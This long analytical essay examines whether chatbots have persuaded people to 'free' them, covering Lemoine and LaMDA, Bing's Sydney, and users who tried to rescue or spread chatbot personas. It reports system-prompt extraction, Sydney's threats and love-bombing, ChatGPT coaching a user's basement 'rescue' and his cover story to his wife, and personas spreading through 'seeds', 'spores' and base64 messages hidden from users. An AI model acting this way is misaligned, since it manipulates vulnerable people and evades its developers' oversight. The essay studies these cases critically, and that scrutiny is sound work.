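In April 2022, Lemoine shared *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, a memo he wrote with an unnamed collaborator, with top executives. In it, he presented LaMDA's case for being a person and asked colleagues to examine it. Blaise Aguera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of Responsible Innovation, looked into the claims and dismissed them. But Aguera y Arcas wrote in The Economist that June that he had increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent.

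Lemoine then spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical activities, and introduced a lawyer to LaMDA. In early June he invited Tiku over to talk to LaMDA. On 6 June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy. Before losing access to his account, he wrote to a 200-person mailing list on machine learning under the subject "LaMDA is sentient". Nobody replied to the message, in which he called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked his colleagues to take good care of it in his absence.

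Tiku's story appeared on 11 June, and Lemoine published the transcript. The story already mentions Lemoine's leave, although Michigan Public described the leave as coming after the publicity. Lemoine told Mind Matters News that he had gone public because creating intelligent entities was "no longer a private decision" and Google should not make it alone.

Google told Reuters on 22 July that it had fired the engineer, according to Cyprus Mail's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022). In a statement that CNN (2022) also carried, Google said he had persistently violated employment and data security policies. It called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded".

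### Who hired the lawyer

Google listed "trying to hire a lawyer to represent the chatbot" among the provocative acts that led to Lemoine's leave, Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*. By this account, the lawyer was Lemoine's idea.

"LaMDA asked me to get an attorney for it," Lemoine told Wired, as *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reported in Fortune. He said that he invited an attorney to his house, that the attorney and LaMDA talked, and that LaMDA chose to retain him. "I was just the catalyst for that," Lemoine said. He added that the attorney had begun filing papers on LaMDA's behalf and that Google had responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Google denied sending one.

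The attorney's own account is missing. Christian, in *Google Engineer Says Lawyer Hired by “Sentient” AI Has Been “Scared Off”*, asked Lemoine for the attorney's name or contact details and got neither. Lemoine said the attorney was a small-time civil rights lawyer who had backed off when major firms threatened him. Lemoine could not say whether the attorney still represented LaMDA, because "I'm not his client."

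In both accounts, Lemoine brought the attorney in, but they differ over who first had the idea. The March interview can't settle this because it contains no request for a lawyer. If LaMDA raised the subject unprompted, its text started a chain of events that reached outside Google. If Lemoine first asked whether it would like a lawyer, it would most likely have said yes, since it tended to agree with him. Lemoine doesn't say in his account how much of the plan was his.

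### Release, authority and resolve

LaMDA never asked to be let out in the interview Lemoine put in his memo. It came closest when it mentioned feeling trapped and having no means of getting out, which Michigan Public quoted as though LaMDA were describing its own captivity. In the transcript, LaMDA was answering a question about what makes it sad, and it spoke generally, saying that such things make "one" feel sad or angry. When Lemoine asked about LaMDA personally, it replied that it was a social person and became sad when it felt trapped and alone. Earlier in the interview, LaMDA had described Fantine, the mistreated factory worker in *Les Misérables*, as trapped in her circumstances with no possible way out. The later answer may simply repeat that theme, as language models often do.

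Lemoine released a transcript, but the reports don't describe any attempt by him to copy LaMDA or connect it to anything new. Employee status and consent to experiments are conditions for LaMDA staying at Google, and his farewell message asked colleagues to look after it there. A blog post of 13 June 2022, also called *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), pointed out that in a film the hero would find a way to release the AI into the world.

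The legal work is a possible exception. When Christian asked what most concerned the attorney, Lemoine answered, "A child held in bondage." A lawyer who thought of his client that way might have sought its freedom, but Lemoine did not say what the filings requested.

Lemoine could hardly have released LaMDA himself. He talked to it through an internal demonstration page that hid which model was answering, and the memo referred readers to a colleague who might know. He told NPR that he had never had access to the parts of the system that would show what it was doing when it said it was meditating. He also told Mind Matters News that LaMDA was all of Google's AI systems connected behind a language model, so switching it off would mean shutting down all of Google. If he believed this, he would not have thought there was a single program he could take out of Google.

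Lemoine could let outsiders talk to LaMDA. By his account, an attorney talked to it at his house, and the reporter Nitasha Tiku certainly talked to it. A boxed AI that wanted to escape would value such visitors, because each is another person to persuade and none answers to the people who run the box. But LaMDA was not sealed off like the imagined AI in the 2002 experiment. Hundreds of Google staff had talked to it, and it could send searches to an outside system.

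Unlike Yudkowsky's gatekeepers, Lemoine had not resolved beforehand to resist persuasion. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, used to introduce him to newcomers as "Google's conscience". A man with that reputation might well side with anyone he thought the company was mistreating.

The system that persuaded Lemoine was also far below human level. When Tiku asked for bold ideas about climate change, LaMDA suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags. Lemoine considered it the best research assistant he had ever had, but he compared it to a child of seven or eight who happened to know physics.

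### Leading questions, editing and faith

Near the start of the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. "Absolutely," it replied. Later his collaborator compared LaMDA to Johnny 5, a film robot who struggles to convince people that he is sentient but finds some friends who recognise it. LaMDA soon said that it needed more of Johnny 5's friends. Google's explanation was that LaMDA tends to follow leading questions and go along with the pattern the user sets (Curtis and Savulescu, *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*).

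During her visit, Tiku asked LaMDA, without coaching, whether it ever thought of itself as a person. It said no and called itself an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that LaMDA had said what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. She then followed his advice on phrasing, and the second conversation was fluent. His explanation is plausible, but it applies to his own conversations too. If LaMDA matched its answers to Tiku's expectations, it would presumably do the same for Lemoine, a priest who expected a person.

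Lemoine had some contrary evidence. He and his collaborator wrote in the memo that LaMDA repeatedly expressed a wish to be respected as a person, sometimes without prompting. They found that some traits varied between personas while others seemed fairly stable, and they gave colleagues links to the full conversations to check. Even if LaMDA's wish for respect was stable, it was different from a wish to leave.

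The published interview is a poor guide to how this unfolded. It combines four conversations Lemoine had on 28 March with five his collaborator had two days later. They shortened it, reordered some exchanges and rewrote some of their own questions, marking those as edited. They did not rewrite LaMDA's answers, though they sometimes joined several into one. The memo explains all this. The short introductory note to the public version, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), discloses the merged conversations and edited questions but not the reordering.

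The editing made LaMDA look more coherent to readers, but it can't explain why Lemoine believed LaMDA was a person, because he had talked to the unedited system. He was already convinced by the time of the interview, and he told LaMDA that the interview was meant to persuade more engineers. When LaMDA asked him to promise that they would treat it well, he promised to do everything he could. He had volunteered for the cause before LaMDA asked, so it did not extract this commitment from him, though the exchange looks that way when read alone.

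Lemoine's faith probably mattered more. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to run experiments to prove it. To NPR he said, "Who am I to tell god where souls can be put?" He decided who was a person by talking to them and listening, whether they had a brain or "a billion lines of code". By that standard, a fluent conversation is nearly enough. Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had claimed it appeared to be alive. That may overlook Lemoine's collaborator, who helped write the memo, but it still suggests that the result depended heavily on who was talking to LaMDA.

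### Persuasion or self-persuasion

One reading of the affair is that a system far below human level moved an insider to act for it. LaMDA's replies changed Lemoine's beliefs, and he then lobbied executives, brought in a lawyer and gave up his career. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, list LaMDA first among their present-day examples of AI persuasion, which they define as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends the change. They note that Google never meant LaMDA to convince Lemoine that it was sentient, and conclude that the system "did manage to inadvertently persuade" him.

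On the other reading, Lemoine persuaded himself. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and returning stock phrases. Some users believed it understood them, and the readiness to see a mind behind simple computer text is now called the ELIZA effect. Kahn reported that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of language models, compared the LaMDA episode to ELIZA within days of Tiku's story. *Google’s ‘Sentient’ Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future*, from Washington University in St. Louis, called the episode "a recursive just-so story" in which an engineer asked a program designed to respond credibly whether it was sentient, and believed the answer.

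Lemoine knew about this danger. In the interview he asked LaMDA whether ELIZA had been a person, and raised the possibility that he was "just projecting or anthropomorphizing". LaMDA's replies described ELIZA as just a collection of keywords, and LaMDA as using language with understanding. Knowing about the danger evidently did not keep Lemoine from believing that LaMDA was sentient, and later users came to believe the same of other chatbots.

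The second reading explains more of the details, including LaMDA's different answer to Tiku and the way its replies echoed whatever its questioners had brought up. But the two readings are compatible, because Burtell and Woodside's definition of AI persuasion is broad enough to include the ELIZA effect, in which a person does most of the persuading himself. The distinction hardly matters to someone designing a box, since the guard could end up opening it either way. It does matter a great deal for the 2002 claim, in which an AI deliberately overcomes a guard's wish to refuse. LaMDA was not talking to someone who wished to refuse it, and there is little sign that it was steering the conversation towards any end.

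SoundLogic, after some thought, regretted releasing Tuxedage, but Lemoine kept to his position even after his employer had rejected it and most experts had ridiculed it. He was still publicly criticizing chatbots in March 2023, when he likened Microsoft's to a train wreck (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient*). According to CNN, he had exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA, while an AI player usually gets one evening. Repeated contact may build a kind of conviction that the role-played runs could not test.

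### "Only have to convince AI researchers and engineers"

People connected the affair with the AI-box argument almost at once. A June 2022 thread on r/SneerClub, a Reddit forum that mocks Yudkowsky and his circle, had a title beginning *Less skeptical of claims that the AI will convince people* to let it out, on the grounds that "it will only have to convince AI researchers and engineers". The title links to a tweet, and it is unclear whether the remark came from the tweet or from the person who posted the thread. One commenter wrote that, on the surface, an AI had just won the AI-box game. Another said that, in Lemoine's place, they would have secretly given LaMDA an anonymous Twitter account on the way out.

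LaMDA did not win the game, since it did not ask for release and nobody released it. The joke about engineers has more merit, because the AI in the 2002 dialogue talks to its original programmers, and people who choose to build such machines may be unusually willing to believe that one has a mind. Engineers as a group were not easy to convince, however. Most of the researchers who commented publicly thought Lemoine was mistaken, and by Google's account so did the hundreds of staff who had used LaMDA.

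An AI may need to convince only one gatekeeper, if that person can open the box alone. Another commenter suggested putting "stubborn jocks" in the chain of command because they would dismiss the AI's pleas as nerdy nonsense. Google did not need them, since Lemoine had to take his case to executives who had not spent months talking to LaMDA about its soul. He told NPR that one of the vice presidents laughed at him.

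## Bing's Sydney in February 2023

Google had kept LaMDA among its own staff, but eight months after Lemoine's story broke, Microsoft gave outsiders a chatbot that behaved much more strangely. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat feature that ran on a language model from its partner OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A limited group of testers got access first. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened several of them, argued with one about what year it was, and told a newspaper columnist that he did not love his wife. The testers published what it wrote, often in full, so outsiders can read the exact words, which they could never do with Yudkowsky's runs.

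"Sydney" was Microsoft's internal codename for the chat feature. Testers learned it by tricking the chatbot into printing its hidden instructions, in one case by posing as an OpenAI developer. Several people got much the same text by different methods, so Willison (2023), in *Bing*, treated it as probably real. The instructions told the chatbot to call itself Bing, to keep the name Sydney secret, and to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". They also stated that it could act only within the chat box. It could only search the web and write replies. People soon used "Sydney" for the persona that tended to appear when a conversation moved away from search and became personal.

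### Two hours with Kevin Roose

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot on the night of 14 February. He told Thompson (2023) that the conversation lasted about two hours, which is close to the minimum for a role-played run, and ran to about 10,000 words. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he wrote that the declarations of love began after about an hour, so the attempt to change his mind took up only the second half.

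Roose mostly led the first half of the conversation. The chatbot initially wrote that it did not want to change any of its rules. Roose then brought up psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires. He suggested that the chatbot's shadow self might want different rules, and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied that what followed was only an experiment, not its real self, and then wrote "I want to be free" and "I want to escape the chatbox."

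Later Roose asked Sydney how it would hack into any system on the internet. It began to describe persuading bank employees to give up customer data and nuclear plant employees to hand over access codes, but a safety filter deleted the message. The doubter in the 2002 dialogue was referring to the same weakness when he said that humans are not secure. In the transcript, however, Sydney never asks Roose to release it, copy it or pass a message to anyone.

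Roose told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it, and asked for a secret. It answered that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. For most of the next hour it kept returning to the subject, whatever he asked about. When he said he was happily married and had just enjoyed a lovely Valentine's Day dinner with his spouse, it told him that the dinner had been boring and the marriage loveless. Roose's column describes it as urging him to leave his wife. In the transcript, the chatbot never explicitly tells him to leave her, but it repeatedly insists that he needs to be with it, which means nearly the same thing.

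The chatbot's attempt at persuasion was poor. It gave Roose no believable reason and contradicted him about his own evening. More than a dozen of its replies ended by asking whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it. He told the chatbot that he suspected manipulation and named the technique, "love-bombing".

He did not act on the chatbot's messages, but he had trouble sleeping afterward and began to worry that such systems would learn to persuade people to do destructive things. A week earlier he had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, but now he wrote that its chatbot was not ready for human contact. The two-hour text conversation changed his mind in a way that would make a gatekeeper more careful.

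Roose was the more skilful persuader in the conversation. When he pressed for darker fantasies, the chatbot called him pushy and manipulative and begged him to end the conversation. He apologised, asked whether they could be friends, moved to a lighter topic and then gradually returned to what it could do without rules. Mowshowitz, in *AI #1*, compared this to the way reporters get information out of people, and the transcript supports the comparison. Ending the chat was the only one of the chatbot's requests that Roose could have granted without losing anything, but he refused and the chatbot gave in.

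### Threats and a wrong date

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, was among those who had extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions, and he posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found his posts, and called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety". He also asked whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. It wrote that it was, but that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first".

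Willison's copy of the full reply makes this less sinister. Von Hagen had asked the chatbot to rank those two things. It did, then listed what it would do if he requested harmful content: add a disclaimer, summarise search results in a harmless way, or perform a similar but harmless task. These measures come almost word for word from the leaked instructions, so the most famous line of the affair seems to be largely a garbled repetition of safety rules. However, the chatbot also warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

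Reports differ on what the chatbot said to von Hagen. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) has it calling him talented and adventurous before complaining of his attempts to manipulate it. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* has it calling him a threat to its "security and privacy". Presumably the accounts differ because he asked more than once and language models rarely repeat their wording, in which case the hostility was more than a single fluke.

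Other testers got cruder threats. The chatbot told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. It then deleted the message, but Lazar had recorded his screen. It also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. A threat works only on someone who thinks it might be carried out, and von Hagen told Time that he felt in no personal danger because the tool's abilities were so limited. The people it threatened responded by publishing its messages.

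The argument about the date began when a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot answered that the film would come out in December 2022, though it correctly gave the day's date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it said the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone had a virus. It then demanded that the user apologise, stop arguing or come back with a better attitude, and provided a button for admitting the mistake. The user posted the exchange on Reddit with a title praising Bing's customer service.

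### Calls to free Sydney

Some exchanges made people feel sorry for the chatbot. When a user showed the chatbot that it could not remember earlier conversations, it wrote that it was sad and scared, and asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison called this a poignant science-fiction story.

After Microsoft restricted the chatbot, users began posting under the hashtag #FreeSydney. PiunikaWeb (2023) collected some of the posts, including one mourning "a good Bing" and another complaining that the change had "nixed usability massively". According to *AI Roundup 003*, some users were grieving, and Bing's Reddit forum was full of anger at Microsoft for "lobotomizing" the chatbot. A petition called *#FreeSydney* (2023) gathered 1,661 signatures. It described Sydney as "a child like weirdo who has trouble following instructions" and called Microsoft's decision understandable. It asked the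 company to preserve a version for the sake of internet history, which is hardly a demand for release. Microsoft evidently did not feel threatened by the campaign, since by August it was printing the slogan on T-shirts and tote bags at a Bing event, as photographs in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Free Sydney T-Shirts & Bag Screen Printing* (2023) show.

Ars Technica's *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* mentions a less playful group. Readers had sent the site several tips about people who believed they had found a way to help the chatbot break free of its restrictions, but the chatbot had made up all of these discoveries. Ars Technica did not report how many people were involved or what they did. Their belief matters more here than the signatures do, because some of them may have been willing to help. However, they had no power to release the chatbot,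 and there is no evidence that they had ever intended to refuse.

Lemoine had reached his view of LaMDA after thousands of messages. He had not tested Bing's chatbot, but based on screenshots he had seen online, he wrote in Newsweek that it "might be sentient" and seemed "more unstable as a persona" than LaMDA, Bove reported. He thought releasing such technology was dangerous, and he did not ask Microsoft to free the chatbot. He wanted companies to test the technology more rigorously before release, including for its potential to manipulate users.

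### Five turns per session

Microsoft responded mainly by shortening the conversations. After the first week, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in chats of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit the intended tone. On 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), the company limited each user to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the chatbot lost the earlier conversation. Testers also found that it would no longer discuss itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

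Limiting the length of chats would have ended Roose's conversation early. He first mentioned the shadow self in his fifteenth message, and Sydney declared its love after he had sent more than forty. The AI-box rules forbid this defence by requiring the gatekeeper to stay for two hours, but operators of real systems don't have to follow such a rule.

Roose could have closed his browser at any time. He stayed because he was curious, much as David McFadzean kept talking to Yudkowsky for about two hours after he was free to go. Being able to leave therefore protects people less than it seems to, because people don't want to leave an interesting conversation. Microsoft's limit worked whatever the user wanted, and the people who set it were not in the conversation.

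The turn limit was no use against short exchanges, such as the single question that drew the threat von Hagen published. It also made the product worse because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, anyone using the chatbot for research would lose the context and have to start again. Microsoft expected little harm, since only about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. But many testers asked for longer conversations, and the following week Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. By June they stood at 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Customers who wanted a more useful search engine had got the limits raised sixfold in about four months, without any persuasion by the chatbot.

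### Bad persuasion, or a bad sign

Sydney was fluent, emotional and persistent, but there is no documented case of anyone leaving a spouse or keeping quiet because of it. Roose apologised when it called him pushy, then carried on with his questions. This record suggests that persuading people is harder than the AI-box argument implies, and that a machine needs more than the ability to talk well to get its way. It is weak evidence about a transhuman AI, since Sydney was limited enough to argue for the wrong year.

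It is also doubtful that Sydney was trying to achieve anything. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said users had made a game of provoking it. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) likened the Roose conversation to improvised theatre, in which each player builds on what the other has offered. The comparison explains the shadow self well, but it fits less well with the tester who only wanted to see a film, or with the declarations of love that continued after Roose asked several times to change the subject.

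Sydney may have kept declaring its love simply because, once a conversation is full of such declarations, another is a likely continuation. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave sensible advice about handles and tines, but soon went back to saying it wanted his love. It looks more like the chatbot was repeating a pattern from earlier in the conversation than carrying out a plan.

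LaMDA, a weaker system, had been much more persuasive with Lemoine. It tended to agree with him, while Sydney contradicted people about their marriages, their phones and their motives. A commenter on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (Hubinger, 2023) thought one of Sydney's most striking traits was its complete lack of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. Another commenter thought this overstated, because Sydney was polite until someone started an argument. The comparison with LaMDA is loose, since Lemoine was sympathetic from the start and several of Sydney's best-known targets were reporters looking for a story. But it suggests anyone worried about persuasion should pay more attention to agreeable chatbots than to menacing ones.

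For many AI safety researchers, the important fact was that a large company had released a product that behaved like this without intending it to. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" in Time. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". In tweets that a commenter on Hubinger's post collected, Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team called the behaviour "a genuine surprise", since Sydney had run in several markets for a year without such a complaint.

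Microsoft had reason to expect something like Sydney's behaviour, though it did not plan it. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to a thread from 23 November 2022 on Microsoft's own forum, in which a user in India described the same rudeness. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the model out without more training.

Hubinger feared that this kind of hostility might be harder to remove from larger models. The commenter who collected Parakhin's tweets thought Microsoft had skipped the training on human ratings that made ChatGPT better behaved, and later wrote that this had been confirmed. That makes Sydney better evidence of Microsoft's haste than of how advanced models naturally behave. vale.rocks' *Bing Sydney* (2025) also blames Microsoft for cutting corners, though it calls the chatbot "horrifically misaligned"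 and says it acted this way without explicit provocation.

Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, remembered Sydney as "our first encounter with manipulative AI". The description fits Sydney's messages better than their effect on people. Sydney may have influenced other chatbots for longer than it influenced people. In 2024 a commenter on Hubinger's post reported similar personas in newer models, which sometimes wrote threatening or manipulative things, and suspected that the published Sydney conversations were in the training text. If that is right, the persona spread to other systems through news reports and Reddit posts, without any gatekeeper deciding to release it.

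## Users who tried to free or protect a chatbot

As far as the reports show, neither Lemoine nor Sydney's sympathisers tried to move a chatbot off its owner's computers. Since 2023 a few users have planned to do that, and at least one has spent money on it. They were customers using a chatbot at home, so none had a gatekeeper's power to release anything. Their cases are relevant to another part of the claim, that conversation alone can make a person want to let a machine out.

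### An engineer who knew the argument

In January 2023, a month before Sydney appeared, a software engineer described on LessWrong how he had fallen in love with a chatbot persona within several days. He had worked in technology for more than ten years, ran a small company and had studied AI safety for a few years. He thought artificial general intelligence was the greatest threat to human survival. He had also thought Lemoine, as an engineer, should have known better. Of the people in these cases, he most resembled the gatekeeper of 2002, because he already had a strong reason to keep an AI in its box.

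He met the persona on Character.AI, a site where users create a character by writing a short description. He described Charlotte, an AGI designed to be the perfect imitation girlfriend. He expected crude flattery, but Charlotte discussed determinism and personal identity with him and answered his sarcasm with sarcasm. He chatted for hours without a break and began to feel that he was talking to a person, even though he knew how language models worked. He reasoned that Charlotte was a character running on a computer much as he was a character running on a brain, so either both of them existed or neither did.

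Charlotte eventually asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, and she asked again when he avoided the question. He finally told her that he could do nothing even if he wanted to, because he had no access to her source code or to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. He had believed for years that releasing an AGI could be a catastrophe, but he did not give that as a reason, so as a gatekeeper he had more or less stopped refusing.

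To get round the problem, he then planned to study language models, build one with a better memory and train it on his exported conversations so that it would behave like Charlotte. If he ever helped to create an AGI, he thought he might give it her character and hope that her fondness for him would restrain it. He later agreed with a friend that the plan could have been disastrous, because it would have taught the new model his psychological weaknesses.

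His infatuation ended by accident when he restarted the chat with the same one-sentence description and asked Charlotte how she was. This time the model played a cynical escort who boasted of having learned to manipulate people and wanted a world ruled by AI. He wrote that if Charlotte had been an actual AGI, he might have been helpless to stop himself from letting her out.

That is a guess, and the gatekeepers in the role-played runs had also guessed badly. He was also depressed after a hard year and had just left a relationship. He had told the model to play an AGI, so a plea from a captive machine was an obvious thing for it to write. One reader thought he had willingly deceived himself for the sake of the experience, and he replied that this was exactly what he had struggled to put into words.

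Even with those allowances, the engineer's account counts against the defender's position in the 2002 dialogue. He knew the argument about boxes, had seen the films about seductive machines and believed the danger was real, but he still wanted to help. The machine was also not transhuman and could not factor a four-digit number.

### James and the computer in his basement

James, a married father in upstate New York who works in technology, went further by buying equipment and building something. He asked reporters to use only his middle name. Gold's *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* draws on chat logs that James shared with CNN. He also told his story in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026).

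James had used ChatGPT since its release, mostly as a search engine. In May 2025 he began thought experiments with it about the nature and future of AI. He believed that it could pick up an old conversation only if he gave it the file. Then it remembered their earlier chats without being given anything. "And that's when I was like, I need to get you out of here," he told Gold. James hadn't known that OpenAI had expanded ChatGPT's memory, so a product update set off his rescue attempt. Neither report describes the chatbot asking for release before James thought of it.

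By June he was trying to "free the digital God from its prison". He spent $900 (nearly $1,000 in Gold's version) on a computer system for his basement, where he meant to house the chatbot. He called the chatbot Eu, from "eunoia", which it had told him was its favourite word. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and where, then wrote commands and scripts for him to copy onto the new machine, coaching him "every step of the way".

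James kept the plan from OpenAI because he feared that the company would shut Eu down if it found out. He described the project as "a top secret mission between me and the bot". But he was typing the plan into OpenAI's own service, so anyone at the company who was looking for escape plans could have read it as he wrote it.

The chatbot also helped James mislead his wife. He had suggested to her that he was building something like Amazon's Alexa. ChatGPT called this a "disarming" choice, rehearsed the story that he was building an Alexa that listened better and remembered, and added, "And it buys us time." That line need not mean ChatGPT was plotting, because James had invented the cover story himself and a model continuing a tale about two conspirators could be expected to write something like it. James now thinks that an earlier conversation about AI becoming sentient had led ChatGPT to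 start role-playing, and that he had not noticed.

James could not have moved ChatGPT to his basement. Its weights stay on OpenAI's servers, and the chatbot cannot send them through a chat window, where a user receives only the text it writes. A home computer of that price could at best run a smaller model published by another developer, perhaps with the old conversations to imitate. James called the result "very slightly cool", and nothing like the conscious companion he had imagined. He devoted nine weeks, money and technical skill to helping Eu, but got it no closer to leaving OpenAI because he had no access to the weights.

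James was still intent on the rescue that summer when he read a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who had gone through a similar delusion with ChatGPT. He recognised himself before he had finished reading, and the article ended his belief. He sent it to friends, who had known he was excited about an AI project but not how far he had gone, and they wrote back to say they were sorry. He sought therapy and contacted Brooks, who had helped found a support group called the Human Line. James is now one of its moderators. He says its members give him the disagreement he never got from ChatGPT, which he called "a frictionless environment".

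James cut himself off from second opinions by keeping the mission secret, much as Yudkowsky's rules cut off the gatekeeper. His certainty faded soon after he read about someone else in his position. He took a low dose of an antidepressant but reported no history of psychosis or delusions. If his case is typical, having guards talk to colleagues would probably do more to keep an AI contained than screening them for mental illness.

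### Three cases from families and lawsuits

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man in Florida, appears to have gone further than James, though most of what is known about him comes from a lawsuit his father filed against Google in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini led his son to believe that it was a "fully-sentient artificial super intelligence" and that he was the one chosen to free it from "digital captivity". Gavalas talked to it by voice as though it were his wife. According to a second Fortune article (2026), he thought it was trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport, and in late September 2025 he went there armed to intercept a truck that never came. He died some days later.

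If the complaint is accurate, this case comes closest to the story told in 2002, because a chatbot claimed to be a captive superintelligence and a man risked his own life and the lives of anyone he met at the airport to get it out. But the plan would not have helped an AI leave Google's servers, since Gemini was not in the warehouse. It looks more like a thriller that the man had been writing with the model and that he alone took to be real.

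Google disputes the father's account of the conversations. According to Court Watch, the company said in its motion to dismiss that Gemini had referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times. Google also said that Gemini had once tried to end a conversation for his safety, and that he had replied that it had misinterpreted him. The judge had not ruled on the motion when Court Watch reported this. Both accounts could be right, since a model may keep up a persona for most of a conversation and occasionally fall back on its safety training.

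Alexander Taylor, 35, who also lived in Florida, had been using AI to write a novel about corporations that use it to take over the world. His father, Kent Taylor, showed WPTV notebooks containing hundreds of messages between his son and a persona called Juliet, and said his son had wanted to develop a bot that would "mimic the human soul". Alexander became distraught because he believed someone had killed Juliet, according to a summary of People's report on Ground News. He died in April 2025. Doctors had earlier diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism, but he had previously used ChatGPT without trouble. His distress came from a wish to protect Juliet, and nothing in these reports suggests he ever intended to resist her.

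Joe Ceccanti's widow, Kate Fox, is suing OpenAI over his death. Her lawyers' account, Tech Justice Law's *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, describes him as an early user of ChatGPT who had no problems with it until OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. They allege that the model's replies then manipulated him into believing that he had broken mathematics and physics, that the conversations turned to AI deities, and that he went through withdrawal and a breakdown when he tried to stop at his wife's urging. In February 2026, Fox's case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. This account comes from only one side of the lawsuit and doesn't describe Ceccanti doing anything for the chatbot, so it is evidence about dependence more than about release.

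### Spiral personas

In 2025, the LessWrong writer Adele Lopez found many people publishing on behalf of chatbots. For her survey, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she went through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the research. She had set out to study psychosis linked to chatbots but came to think it was the exception. A larger group of users had chatbots that had taken on oddly similar personas, which wrote at length about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness. She called these spiral personas.

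Lopez describes a typical course by month, though she warns that the timing and even the order varied:

- In April 2025 the user, often with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports having "awakened" ChatGPT or met an entity inside it.
- In May the user introduces the persona to other people with a manifesto that it has written. User and persona now call themselves a "dyad".
- In June the persona begins to direct a project.
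- By July it writes nearly everything that the account posts, including long exchanges with other people's personas.
- In August many users return to their earlier interests. Lopez credits OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o that month, although some users had already left, most often because the persona had told too blatant a lie.

The projects were mostly ways to create more personas or keep an existing one going. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half of them worked, even on the newer GPT-5. A "spore" stores enough information about one persona for it to continue elsewhere. Users also founded forums and websites, campaigned for AI rights and published long treatises, often with the stated purpose of getting these ideas into the training text of future models. Two personas conversed in base64, a standard encoding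 that looks like gibberish to a human reader. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence. The users relaying the messages presumably didn't know what they contained.

Spores are the part of this most relevant to the AI-box experiment. James tried to move a model, which no customer can do. A spore moves only the description of a character, which fits in a text file, and many large models can then play the part. The software engineer had a similar idea when he planned to train a new model on his conversations with Charlotte. Lopez reports that users fairly often carried a persona from ChatGPT to another company's model, and that the suggestion often seemed to come from the chatbot. So one ordinary user can move a persona out of its developer's control without any gatekeeper's agreement. But the persona is far less than the AI that Yudkowsky had in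 mind. The weights and whatever abilities they carry stay behind, and the persona then runs on another company's servers, under that company's control.

The survey shows that the pattern exists but gives little evidence of how common it is or who started it. Lopez does not count the confirmed cases, and she looked for a particular kind of account and kept the ones that fitted. The personas could resemble one another because users copied one another's prompts. Lopez thinks the main themes mostly arose independently, because users were upset to find their private insights on other people's pages. Even if she is right, people who use the same model should expect similar output whether or not the model has goals.

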